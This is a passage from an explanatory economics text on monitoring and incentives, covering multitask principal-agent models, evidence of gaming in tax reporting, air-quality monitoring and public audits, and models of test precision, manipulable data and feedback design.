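Extra workers may also explain part of the gain. During the first month, one student counted 17 people at 13 stations, and lines sent their unauthorized helpers away when important visitors came. Curtains would have made it easier to keep these helpers working. Bernstein reports output per line, so the figures don't measure how much each worker produced.

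Bernstein also notes that the results come from one factory and may not hold elsewhere. The plan was to take the curtains down again and see whether output fell, but the factory did not want to disrupt production during its busiest season. By the time that season ended, the factory was already reorganizing the lines.

Being watched can also make people work faster. Bernstein cites a 2009 study in which Mas and Moretti found that supermarket cashiers became more productive when a faster colleague could see them. The curtains did not remove this kind of pressure, because the workers inside could still see one another.

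## When the agent shifts its conduct to what is not recorded

The output and defect figures in Bernstein's factory probably covered most of what its managers wanted from a production line, but many jobs have important parts that no record covers. If the principal starts rewarding the recorded part, the agent may neglect the rest, and the principal can end up worse off than before.

### Paying for one task out of several

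*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides effort among several tasks. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on creative thinking and writing.

In the model, the agent puts effort t₁ into a recorded task and t₂ into an unrecorded one, at a personal cost C(t₁,t₂). The principal gains B(t₁,t₂) and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit on the record. The record equals t₁ plus noise with variance σ², and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

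α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The subscripts stand for rates of change. B₁ is the principal's gain from a little more of the recorded task, and B₂ is the gain from a little more of the unrecorded one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unrecorded work the agent drops for each extra unit of recorded work. The numerator is therefore the principal's net gain from the shift in effort, and the denominator reduces the bonus to allow for risk.

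If the tasks compete for the agent's time, the best bonus is lower than it would be for the recorded task alone. It can be zero or negative when the record is perfectly accurate. If doing one task makes the other easier, the best bonus is higher.

Suppose a teacher willingly spends 10 hours a week on basic skills and 10 on reasoning. An hour of basic skills is worth 1 to the school and an hour of reasoning 3, so the week's teaching is worth 40. Changing these hours by x and y gives the teacher a disutility of ½x² + ½y² + 0.6xy.

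The school then introduces a test that measures the hours spent on basic skills exactly, and pays a bonus of 0.64 per hour. The teacher does best by adding one hour of basic skills and dropping 0.6 hours of reasoning. The test shows a 10% improvement, but the school gains 1 from basic skills and loses 1.8 from reasoning, and the change costs the teacher 0.32. The bonus only moves money from the school to the teacher, so total value falls from 40 to 38.88.

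The result depends on how much the unrecorded task is worth. If an hour of reasoning were also worth 1, the same bonus would raise total value by 0.08.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use a more extreme version to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Here the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, so even a small bonus for speed draws all the builder's attention away from courtesy and detail. If the job is worthless without those, a fixed wage is best, even for a builder who does not mind risk. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward punctuality, which fits the model because commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Another plausible explanation Holmstrom and Milgrom mention for the lack of bonuses in home building is that homeowners often change the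 design partway through, which voids the deadline.

### Having the data and using them

By the replication argument, the school could have given the test without paying a bonus and lost only the cost of the test, so the rest of the loss comes from tying pay to the results rather than from having them.

A school that understood the trade-off might want to penalize high test scores. In the example, the formula gives a best bonus of −0.8, a deduction for each hour spent on basic skills, which would push the teacher toward teaching reasoning. But if the teacher can freely lower the scores, a deduction will only produce low scores, so the school should ignore the test.

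The school can still lose if it misjudges how the tasks compete, or if it can't keep the scores from influencing promotions.

The principal can also redesign the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two workers should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the remaining tasks to the other. A school can safely pay a bonus based on the test to a teacher who teaches only basic skills, because that teacher has no reasoning lessons to neglect.

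### A different line on the tax return

In the field, it is easy to confuse a principal that lost from having more data with one that gained, but by less than its records suggest. Ecuador's corporate income tax is an example. The tax authority can calculate a firm's minimum revenue by adding up the purchases its customers report, its card sales, its exports and its bank interest. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notifications about past returns that showed less revenue than this minimum, and asked the firms to correct them.

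*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the firms' returns before and after the notifications. Firms almost never amend old returns unprompted, so the notifications very likely caused the changes. The firms had already finished the transactions covered by those returns, so they could change only what they reported.

Most firms did nothing, and between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the tax year. Some of the e-mails never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

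Firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notification stated the authority's figure, but only 36 cents when it did not. In both cases they also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by only about 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy for firms that knew the figure.

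Some of the added costs may have been real. Firms in Ecuador sometimes leave out both revenue and costs, because a small firm with a high profit rate is less likely to attract an audit. But 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. The line that firms changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is also hard to check. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake.

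The notifications brought in about $2 million. If every firm in the last two rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax would have risen by $193 million. The data were therefore worth much less than they seemed, but the authority still collected more than it would have without them.

Making firms report more revenue could, in theory, have reduced the tax collected. In Carrillo and colleagues' model, a firm's audit risk depends on its profit as a share of revenue. When reported revenue is higher, an extra dollar of false costs lowers that share by less, and so may add less to the risk. Some firms might then add more than a dollar of costs for each extra dollar of revenue. On average firms did not, although the study cannot show whether they later avoided transactions that would leave a record.

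### A different day

Agents can also change when they act. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particle pollution, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. A county that fails faces costly controls on its factories and may lose federal money for roads. To save money, the agencies run many monitors only one day in six, and for years the EPA published the dates in advance.

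Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure daily air quality around 1,193 sites monitored one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% where recent readings had exceeded the annual limit. There was no gap around monitors that ran daily, and the gap disappeared where a one-in-six-day monitor closed permanently.

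Local governments seem to have contributed. They were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can move production between days more easily than power plants can.

Zou tested whether polluters had simply moved their emissions to unmonitored days, which would have left the air no cleaner overall. The test compared sites whose monitors closed with similar sites in the same state. After a closure, pollution rose on what would have been monitored days and hardly changed on the others. Monitoring seems to have cleaned the air slightly on one day in six without making it dirtier on the other five.

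The EPA's records made the air look cleaner than it was, though the agency was no worse off in terms of pollution. Suppose a county averages 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on monitored days, and levels are 7% higher on its other days. The true average is then about 15.3, above the limit of 15 that applied during the study. A regulator that takes the record at face value will wrongly conclude that the county meets the limit, but one that knows about the gap can correct for it.

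The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared estimated pollution at individual sites on days when the monitor was on and days when it was off, from 2016 to 2020.

| | Sites tested | Sites with worse air when off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent monitors | 423 | 151 | 35.7% |
| Daily monitors | 609 | 22 | 3.6% |

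At 173 of the intermittent sites, the air was worse when the monitor was off, while at 17 it was worse when the monitor was on. Thirty-one of the 173 sites would go from meeting the stricter 2024 limit to exceeding it if their readings accounted for the gap.

The EPA Office of Inspector General cautions that these results do not show malicious behavior at any particular site. It did not exclude wildfires and similar events, and the EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings. The pollution estimates also rely partly on the monitors' own readings, which exist only for days when the monitors run, so the method might create some of the gap. A separate nationwide analysis found that at sites monitored every third day, air was about 9% worse on unmonitored days, but it was inconclusive for sites monitored every sixth day. Zou found a clear gap at the sixth-day sites and no significant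 gap at the third-day sites. Both studies indicate that intermittent records can mislead, but they differ on which schedule is the problem.

Daily air monitors have gaps in their data because agencies sometimes switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined whether this happened when local governments expected bad air. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that stopped working during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Over several years, its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with pollution alerts. They then examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

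EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation to Mu and colleagues, that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. Either way, the record leaves out some of the worst days. Switching off a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, but it again makes the data less informative than they seem.

### A different procedure

In Chile, audits shifted public purchasing away from open auctions and towards direct contracts, which let public bodies choose a supplier themselves if they can justify it. The government had been encouraging auctions, and the national comptroller, which audits public bodies, expected its audits to help.

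Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared public bodies just above and just below a cutoff in a secret score that the comptroller used in 2011 and 2012 to help decide whom to audit. The two groups were much alike, but those above the cutoff were more likely to be audited. They found that audits made public bodies use fewer auctions and more direct contracts. More than half of the added direct contracts cited an emergency, the justification most open to abuse.

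Fewer suppliers competed as a result, and more contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices also seemed to rise for the products Gerardino and colleagues could compare, though they treat this evidence as only suggestive.

An auction has more steps than a direct contract, so auditors have more to check. The comptroller's checklist had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and four to seven for direct contracts. If an officer makes a mistake at 2% of the steps, auditors making 53 checks will find about one mistake per auction, while auditors making five checks will find about one in every ten direct contracts. In practice the difference was smaller, since some checks apply to both procedures. In the 105 contracts on which the comptroller kept detailed notes, auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable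 direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions.

Legal penalties were rare, but officers had other reasons to worry, including their careers and reputations. In a survey of 213 officers, 73% rated the overall consequences of a detected infraction as at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income.

Gerardino and colleagues considered two other explanations. Officers might have thought that a body under audit was unlikely to be audited again soon, or the audit might have taken so much time that real emergencies followed. They found little support for either in the survey or the comptroller's records.

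Here the principal probably got less of what it wanted, at least in competition for contracts. The study doesn't compare that loss with any misconduct the audits prevented, and a direct contract is sometimes the better choice. The harm also came from how the comptroller used its checks. It could have kept all the information and given less weight to minor mistakes in auctions.

### When surprise helps

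If the agent behaves well only on announced inspection days, unannounced inspections make the record representative of its conduct, but they do not always improve that conduct.

Suppose running cleanly for a day costs a factory 1, and a clean reading on a monitored day is worth 4 to it. If the regulator announces one monitored day in six, the factory runs cleanly only on that day. If the regulator instead picks days at random with the same frequency, running cleanly on any given day brings an expected benefit of 4/6, which is less than the cost. The factory therefore never runs cleanly, and the regulator loses the one clean day in six that it got by announcing.

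If a clean reading is worth 9, the expected benefit is 1.5, so the factory runs cleanly every day. With these costs, surprise inspections improve conduct only if a clean reading is worth more than 6. A regulator that offers less could announce the dates and accept good behavior only on those days, or it could inspect more often. But surprise inspections would at least give it an accurate picture of the pollution.

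An agent that runs the monitor is also hard to surprise. Many particle monitors use filters that technicians must collect by hand, so somebody must know the dates. Zou doubts that even a random calendar drawn up a year ahead would stay secret from polluters, because local governments appear to help coordinate the response. In December 2024 the EPA agreed to stop publishing its calendar and to send it only to those who need it. This may stop some factories from planning around it, but state and local agencies still have the dates. The cycle is also regular, so anyone who learns one date can work out the rest.

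The timing of monitoring makes no difference to the other two problems. An Ecuadorian firm can add false costs no matter when the authority checks its revenue, and a Chilean officer who expects auctions to produce more infractions has a reason to avoid them no matter when the audit comes.

### When broader coverage helps

More coverage helps if it includes the times or places to which the agent would otherwise shift its conduct. For air quality, that means monitoring every day. Daily monitoring used to cost much more, but by January 2025 a continuous automatic monitor cost about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that uses filters. The share of fine-particle sites on intermittent schedules fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

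An agency can still switch off a continuous monitor when it suits the agency. Mu and colleagues suggest making this less rewarding by filling in missing days with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites. Nearby monitors could supply estimates for about 39% of the missing fine-particle readings, and models that use satellite data could cover every day. The EPA also committed to building a tool to flag suspicious sites by the end of January 2026.

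In Ecuador, the tax authority would need to check costs as well as revenue. Reports from suppliers cover only some of a firm's costs, and the authority needs an expensive audit to tell whether the rest are real. Carrillo and colleagues suggest the government could instead let firms deduct only costs that are easy to verify. A tax on revenue alone would remove the incentive to invent costs but would distort production in other ways.

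Broader coverage can also make an existing measure useful. Suppose the school in the earlier example can now measure the hours spent on reasoning exactly. A bonus for reasoning alone can raise total value from 40 to at most 44.5. If the school also pays for basic skills, with bonuses of 3 and 1, total value reaches 45. The basic-skills test, which the school should have ignored when it was the only measure, now adds 0.5 to total value.

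Chile's comptroller already made plenty of checks, but auctions faced more of them than direct contracts did. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the steps in each auction, auditing more direct contracts, and looking harder at the reasons officers give for avoiding an auction. Checking fewer steps may catch fewer mistakes in auctions, but it would give officers less reason to avoid them.

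## When a more precise test attracts more gaming

Even if a record covers everything the principal cares about, the agent may be able to improve the record without improving anything else. Students can hire coaches and retake tests, and borrowers can spread their spending over several credit cards to look less indebted. A more precise test can attract more of this gaming because it makes the gaming more likely to benefit the agent.

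*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that a principal who approves or rejects applicants can be worse off with a more precise test, even if the extra precision is free.

### A test that applicants can prepare for

In the model, each applicant knows its own ability θ, but the principal does not. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant. Its value to the principal rises with the applicant's ability and is negative if ability is too low. The average applicant is not worth approving, so without a test the principal would reject everyone.

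An applicant chooses an effort e, which costs it e/θ, so effort is cheaper for abler applicants. The principal sees only a score

s = e + ε/ρ,

where ε is random noise and ρ is the precision of the test. Effort raises the score but is otherwise wasted. The principal approves applicants whose scores pass some standard, but it can't commit to the standard in advance.

There is always an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort and the principal rejects everyone. If the test is precise enough, there is also an equilibrium in which only applicants above some level of ability make an effort. Si and Zhou study this second equilibrium, which is the best one for both sides when precision is high.

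A more precise test makes applicants less likely to pass by luck without making an effort, or to fail by bad luck after making one. This makes effort more likely to succeed, so some less able applicants, whom the principal would rather reject, respond strategically by starting to make an effort.

### Why the payoff rises and then falls

Si and Zhou simulate a simple version in which applicants either prepare for the test or don't. Ability is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the principal's payoff from approving an applicant is the applicant's ability minus 11. Preparing costs the applicant 8 divided by ability and raises the expected score from 0 to 1. Noise in the score is normally distributed. The equilibrium changes with precision as follows.

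| Precision | Lowest ability that prepares | Approved without preparing | Approved after preparing | Principal's average payoff | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 11.0 | 6.5% | 79% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 2.7 | 10.0 | 4.8% | 85% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 1.1% | 96% | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

At a precision of 2.33, only applicants worth approving prepare. If precision rises slightly, applicants with abilities just below 11 start preparing too. Approving them reduces the principal's payoff very little, so the direct effects of greater precision outweigh that loss and the payoff rises.

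Raising precision from 2.7 to 4, by contrast, lowers the principal's average payoff. The principal gains 0.06 from fewer lucky passes and 0.08 from fewer unlucky failures. But applicants with abilities between 8.5 and 10 now prepare too, and nearly all of them pass. Approving one of them reduces the principal's payoff by 1 to 2.5, and together these approvals reduce its average payoff by 0.26.

The direct effects shrink as the test improves, because little is left to gain once 96% of those who prepare pass and 99% of those who don't fail. But an applicant who starts to prepare goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. Si and Zhou prove that the strategic effect therefore outweighs the direct effects when precision is high enough.

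The damage is limited in this example. Nobody with an ability below 8 will ever prepare, because approval would not be worth the preparation. Even with a perfectly precise test, the principal's average payoff is 0.35, compared with 0 without a test.

### Who gains from precision

Once precision is high, making the test more precise leaves applicants better off on average, even after accounting for their extra effort. In the example, the share approved rises from 45% at a precision of 2.7 to 70% at 6. The least able applicants do worse, because they never prepare and now have almost no chance of passing by luck.

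This has an odd implication for discrimination. Suppose two groups are equally able, but the test has a precision of 6 for the first and 4 for the second, perhaps because of a language barrier. The principal approves 70% of the first group and 63% of the second, but earns 0.36 per applicant from the first and 0.44 from the second. If it could invite applications from only one group, it would choose the second, even though it approves that group less often.

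Si and Zhou suggest that the same reasoning could explain why some universities have made admissions tests optional. They offer no direct evidence, and they mention other research suggesting that universities may be responding to social pressure. Their model also treats all preparation as waste, but a university has less reason to discourage preparation that teaches students something useful.

### Where the result stops

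The result depends on the principal being unable to commit to a standard. In Si and Zhou's main version, applicants can choose any amount of effort. If there is almost no noise, an applicant will meet a standard of 11 only if its ability is above 11, since otherwise the effort would outweigh the benefit of approval. By committing to that standard, the principal could approve exactly the applicants it wants and earn 0.80 on average.

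Without commitment, the principal would not keep to the standard of 11. If only good applicants tried to reach 11, a score just below it would almost certainly belong to a good applicant who had been unlucky, and the principal would want to approve that applicant. The same temptation to forgive bad luck weakens incentives in Crémer's model. Applicants expect this leniency, so less able ones try too. The standard falls to about 7.8, where near misses are no longer worth approving on average, and the principal earns only 0.28.

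Si and Zhou prove that if the principal can commit to a standard, more precision always helps it, as one would expect from the replication argument. Committing publicly to a less precise test also helps, but less than committing to a standard. A principal that chooses the precision in secret gains nothing from being able to choose a less precise test, because the applicants know it prefers the most precise test available whatever they do.

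Competition between applicants can replace the principal's commitment to a standard. If two applicants want one job and the principal has to fill it, the principal will pick the one with the higher score. It has no standard to relax, and as the noise in the test disappears, it always gets the better applicant.

The result also depends on approval being all or nothing. Si and Zhou give a contrasting example in which the agent's reward is the market's estimate of its ability. There, as in Holmstrom's model of career concerns, the agent inflates its results more when the measure is more precise, but the market allows for this and still learns more about the agent's ability.

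### When some people are better at gaming

The market can subtract the inflation if everyone inflates their score by the same amount. But if some people are better at gaming than others, a high score may indicate either quality or skill at gaming. Frankel and Kartik (2019) find in *Muddled Information* that as the stakes rise, agents' behavior reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would do if nobody were judging them.

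Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how a principal should use such data. For example, a search engine wants to rank websites by their relevance η, but it sees only

x = η + mβγ,

where γ is the site's skill at gaming, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is the weight the ranking puts on the data. The more weight the search engine gives the data, the more the sites manipulate them.

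Suppose relevance and skill at gaming are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m = 1. If the search engine ignored the data and ranked every site the same, its average squared error would be 1. The table shows the error for other weights, assuming the search engine corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| How the search engine chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| As if nobody would respond | 1 | 1.00 |
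| By re-estimating until the weight fits the gamed data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| By committing to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A search engine that doesn't expect gaming does no better than one that ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight helps a lot, but committing to an even lower weight is better. A weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the data the search engine has, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate.

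The principal must be able to commit to this decision rule. Once sites respond to a weight of 0.59, the data become accurate enough that the search engine would want to raise the weight to 0.74. Competition can make the commitment harder to keep, since a bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to its rivals. The advice may also be wrong if the principal values the skill that gaming reveals, as a college might if it wants students who are good at studying for tests.

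Letting more people observe an agent's actions can also make those actions less informative for the people already observing them, as *Muddled Information* shows. If a second principal in the example starts using the data, the agent has twice as much to gain from gaming. Even after both principals adjust their weights, the data explain only 50% of the variation in quality, down from 68%.

### One score instead of all the data

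A lender may do better not to see all the data on a borrower if it can't commit to underusing the data. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that sees several features of a borrower and combines them into a single score. The lender sees only the score.

The best formula underweights some features, especially those that people differ most in their ability to distort, and overweights others so that the score is still right on average. A lender who saw the separate features would want to correct the weights, and borrowers would expect this and go back to distorting the underweighted features. A lender who sees only the score has no better option than to accept it.

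Here the intermediary has to commit to its formula, but the lender doesn't have to commit to anything. The lender must have no other way to see the features.

The gain from using a score can be very small. In one of Ball's examples, two features are equally good evidence of quality, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much. On a scale where ignoring the data gives an error of 1, a lender who sees both features has an error of 0.3770. The best score lowers this to 0.3764 by moving a little weight from the second feature to the first. A lender who saw both features and could commit to a decision rule would lower it to 0.3747. If the two features were equally easy to game in every respect, the score would not help.

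Adding random noise makes the score worse in Ball's model, because the agent cares only about the average decision and so distorts just as much. Random weights might discourage distortion if the agent disliked risk. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) also finds that randomization has no value in a model of testing a strategic agent.

### Tests that are noisy on purpose

Randomness can be valuable when the decision is whether to approve or reject. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a regulator who tests products that their makers can secretly doctor, such as cars with software that lowers emissions only during a test. Larger improvements cost more to fake.

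Suppose a car's margin is how far its emissions are below the legal limit, and is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2. If the car is approved, the regulator's payoff is this margin and the maker's is 1. Making the car look d units cleaner costs the maker γd/(1 + d). The table shows the regulator's average payoff under the best test that has a fixed pass mark and under the best test of any kind.

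| Cost of faking (γ) | Best fixed pass mark | Best test of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

When faking is expensive, the regulator can set the pass mark at a margin of 1. A maker whose car just meets the legal limit finds it barely worth faking the extra unit, and a maker with a dirtier car won't try. Every legal car therefore passes and every illegal one fails, although many of the legal ones cheat to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification.

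If γ is 1.3, even a pass mark of 2 doesn't prevent cheating. Faking a pass would cost the maker of a car just over the legal limit only 0.87, so the maker would cheat and gain 0.13. The best test gives such a car a 13% chance of passing honestly, which removes the reason to cheat. The chance falls to zero for cars with margins below about −1.33. The regulator approves a few illegal cars at random to avoid approving many more whose makers cheated.

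When γ is 1, cheating would be worthwhile for every car if reaching a fixed pass mark guaranteed approval. The regulator therefore has to reject some legal cars too. It approves cars that appear to have a margin of 2 only 80% of the time, which makes cheating less attractive.

The regulator must be able to commit to the test, but it gains nothing from also committing to follow the result, because cars that pass are worth approving on average and cars that fail are not. But the regulator must not see the readings behind the result. In the example with a γ of 1.3, the legal cars all appear to have a margin of 2, while the illegal ones show their true emissions. A regulator who saw the readings would reject every illegal car, and makers who expected this would cheat again.

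Data on the cheating itself are more useful. If the regulator can see how much a maker has falsified, it can discount the result, and the prospect of that discount deters cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when falsification costs nothing, a test can provide useful information only if the regulator can detect the falsification.

### Does a measure fail once it becomes a target?

The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a slightly different claim, that a statistical relationship tends to break down when somebody tries to use it for control.

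The original is closer to what happens in these models. Suppose all the websites in Frankel and Kartik's example are equally good at gaming. Once the search engine starts using the data, every site's number rises by the same amount, and the old relationship between the number and relevance no longer holds. But the search engine can subtract the increase to recover each site's relevance, so the number is still a perfect measure.

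Frankel and Kartik point out that a measure can also remain fully informative when agents change their behavior by different amounts. This happens if better agents can raise their results more easily and the principal wants to reward them more. Each type of agent then chooses a different level of results, so the principal can tell the types apart.

The popular version is literally true in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model when faking is free and the principal can't detect it, since everyone can then produce any result. In the other examples, using the measure as a target makes it less accurate, but a principal that understands the gaming can usually still learn something from it. The principal may need to read the results differently or commit to relying on them less.

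There is some field evidence that this works. Ball cites an experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, who estimated how people would manipulate their data and designed a decision rule to account for it. The rule outperformed one trained without accounting for manipulation.

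## When the agent learns what the monitoring shows

In the gaming models, only the principal learns anything from the data while the agent can still respond. Many monitoring systems also show the agent its own record partway through the job, in a dashboard, a midterm review or a manager's remark. The replication argument assumes this doesn't happen.

### A bonus for two good records

Suppose an agent works for two periods under the poor log from the work-or-shirk example. Each period, a good record appears with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it shirks, and working costs the agent 1. The principal pays a bonus B at the end if both records are good, and nothing otherwise.

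If the agent sees neither record until the end, it expects 0.64B − 2 from working in both periods and 0.16B from shirking in both. It therefore works throughout if

B ≥ 2/(0.64 − 0.16) = 4.17.

At this bonus, the agent does worse by working in only one period than by working in both. The principal pays 2.67 on average, compared with 4 under a separate bonus of 2.5 for each good record.

Now suppose the agent sees its first record before the second period begins. If the record is good, working raises its expected pay by 0.4 × 4.17 = 1.67, which is more than the cost of 1. If the record is bad, the bonus is lost and the agent stops working. The average gain across the two records is 0.8 × 1.67 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.33, the same gain the uninformed agent expected from working in the second period. But for an agent that knows its record to always work, the gain must cover the cost after every record,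 not just on average.

Feedback also weakens the incentive to work in the first period. The informed agent can shirk at first and then work only if its record is good anyway. This earns it 0.93 on average, compared with 0.87 if it works at first and stops after a bad record.

To get the informed agent to work after every record, the principal has to pay at least 4 on average, and at least 5 after two good records. If total pay cannot exceed 4.5, the principal can get the agent to work in both periods only if the agent doesn't learn its first record before deciding whether to work in the second.

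A bonus that requires only one good record has the opposite problem. An agent who learns that its first record was good knows it will get the bonus, so it stops working.

Feedback, like announced inspection dates, can make new patterns of behavior possible. With a bonus of 4, the uninformed agent would shirk in both periods, but the informed agent would shirk in the first, then work in the second if its first record was good. A principal can choose between these outcomes if it controls what the agent learns, but not if the agent sees the record automatically.

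### Why an informed agent is harder to steer

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) considers a regulator who wants a depositor to keep money in a bank. The regulator pays the depositor nothing and can influence the decision only by providing information, such as stress test results.

Suppose the bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying earns the depositor 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is not, while withdrawing earns nothing. With no further information, the depositor would withdraw. But the regulator can commit to recommending "stay" whenever the bank is solvent and 90% of the time when it is insolvent. A depositor who hears "stay" then breaks even on average by staying, and so is willing to follow the advice.

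Suppose the depositor also reads a newspaper that is right about the bank 70% of the time. After good news, staying has an expected gain of 0.63 and an expected loss of at most 0.30, so the depositor would stay even if the regulator always recommended staying. After bad news, the expected gain is 0.27 and the expected loss can reach 0.70, so the depositor will follow advice to stay only if the regulator gives it in at most 39% of the cases in which the bank is insolvent.

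The depositor has 0.33 to spare after good news, but the regulator can't use that surplus to make staying more attractive after bad news. Without the newspaper, a single constraint averaged the two cases. The table shows how the regulator's influence shrinks as the newspaper becomes more accurate.

| How often the newspaper is right | Most often the depositor can be made to stay when the bank is insolvent |
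|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 90% |
| 57.5% | 81% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 82.5% | 33% |
| 100% | Never |

A newspaper that is right less than about 53% of the time makes no difference, because the depositor would withdraw whatever it reported.

These figures assume that the regulator knows what the newspaper reported and can tailor its advice to the report. If the regulator has to ask the depositor what the report said, it can implement even fewer outcomes, because the depositor could lie about the news and then ignore the advice. This is another case of the double deviation.

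Bergemann and Morris report that giving the decision-maker more information, as ranked by Blackwell's order, shrinks the set of attainable outcomes in every decision problem, and that only more information in this sense does so. Their *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (2016) extends the result to games with many players by generalizing Blackwell's order.

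More information in Blackwell's sense helps the principal in Grossman and Hart's model and in Chen's. In both, the data arrive after the agent has acted and affect only what the principal can reward. But when the agent sees the data before it acts, each signal it might see adds a constraint on the principal.

Bergemann and Morris's result requires that the adviser can supply any information it likes, so a poorly informed player misses nothing. As they explain in *Information Design* (2019), giving players more information generally lets them base their actions on more facts, but has the opposing effect of adding incentive constraints. If a principal doesn't know which road is blocked, a driver who does can make deliveries that the principal could not otherwise have arranged.

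### Silence first, then full transparency

If the principal wants the agent in the two-period example to work after every record, the agent costs less to motivate when it doesn't know what the monitoring shows. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) study a different case, in which hiding information from the agent gets more effort but also requires larger rewards.

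The agent in the model decides at each moment whether to work. Work may eventually produce a single success, which only the principal sees. The principal values the effort itself, and the success is only evidence of it. For example, a law firm profits from an associate's billable hours while it waits for proof that the associate is good enough to become a partner.

The principal commits in advance to a rule about what it will tell the agent and to a reward for success, which may depend on when the success occurs. It pays the reward only at the end, so the payment can't reveal what the monitoring shows.

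An agent who learns that it has succeeded stops working, since it can earn nothing more. An uninformed agent keeps working, but the principal has to offer it more because the agent knows that it may have already succeeded and that further work would then be wasted.

Ely and colleagues prove that the best scheme has at most two phases. In the first, the principal says nothing and the agent works continuously. In the second, the principal tells the agent as soon as it succeeds. An agent who succeeded during the silent phase learns this when that phase ends.

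Suppose a month of work is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent 0.2. An agent who has not yet succeeded has a 50% chance of doing so in any six months of work, and the deadline is too distant to matter. The formulas then give a silent phase of 12 months. The reward is 6.9 for a success in that year and 1.7 for a later one.

By the end of the silent year, the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that it has already succeeded. Its effort is then only a quarter as likely to earn the reward as it would be if the agent knew it had not succeeded, so the reward has to be four times as large.

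| | Full transparency from the start | Silence for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Average months of work | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| Average pay | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Agent's average gain after the cost of effort | 0 | 2.8 |
| Principal's average payoff | 6.9 | 8.5 |

The silent phase helps both sides here. It is worthwhile for the principal only if the agent's disutility from effort is less than half of the effort's value to the principal. For each extra hour of work that silence produces, the principal has to compensate the agent for that disutility and also give it a rent at least as large.

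The principal stays silent first because a large reward late in the job makes the agent want to pause early and save its effort for later. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the earlier rewards too. If the second year were silent, the principal would therefore have to offer a larger reward for success in the first year as well. If an agent who paused could never start again, this problem would disappear, and the principal could stay silent throughout and still leave the agent no rent.

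Some informal evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Ely and colleagues cite David Maister, who observed in a 1993 study of professional partnerships that partners often withhold information about performance to prolong an associate's trial period. Maister advised against the practice because it can discourage strong performers. In the model, this discouragement means the firm has to offer a larger reward, but withholding the information may still be worthwhile.

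The case for silence also depends on success being a one-time event. If the agent can succeed repeatedly and monitoring is free, the principal does best to keep the agent fully informed and reward every success. If monitoring costs the principal more than effort costs the agent, some silence is useful again. The principal can divide the job into short intervals and, in each one, stop monitoring after the first success without telling the agent. This reduces monitoring, and the agent keeps working because it doesn't know whether the principal is still checking.

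### Withholding evaluations

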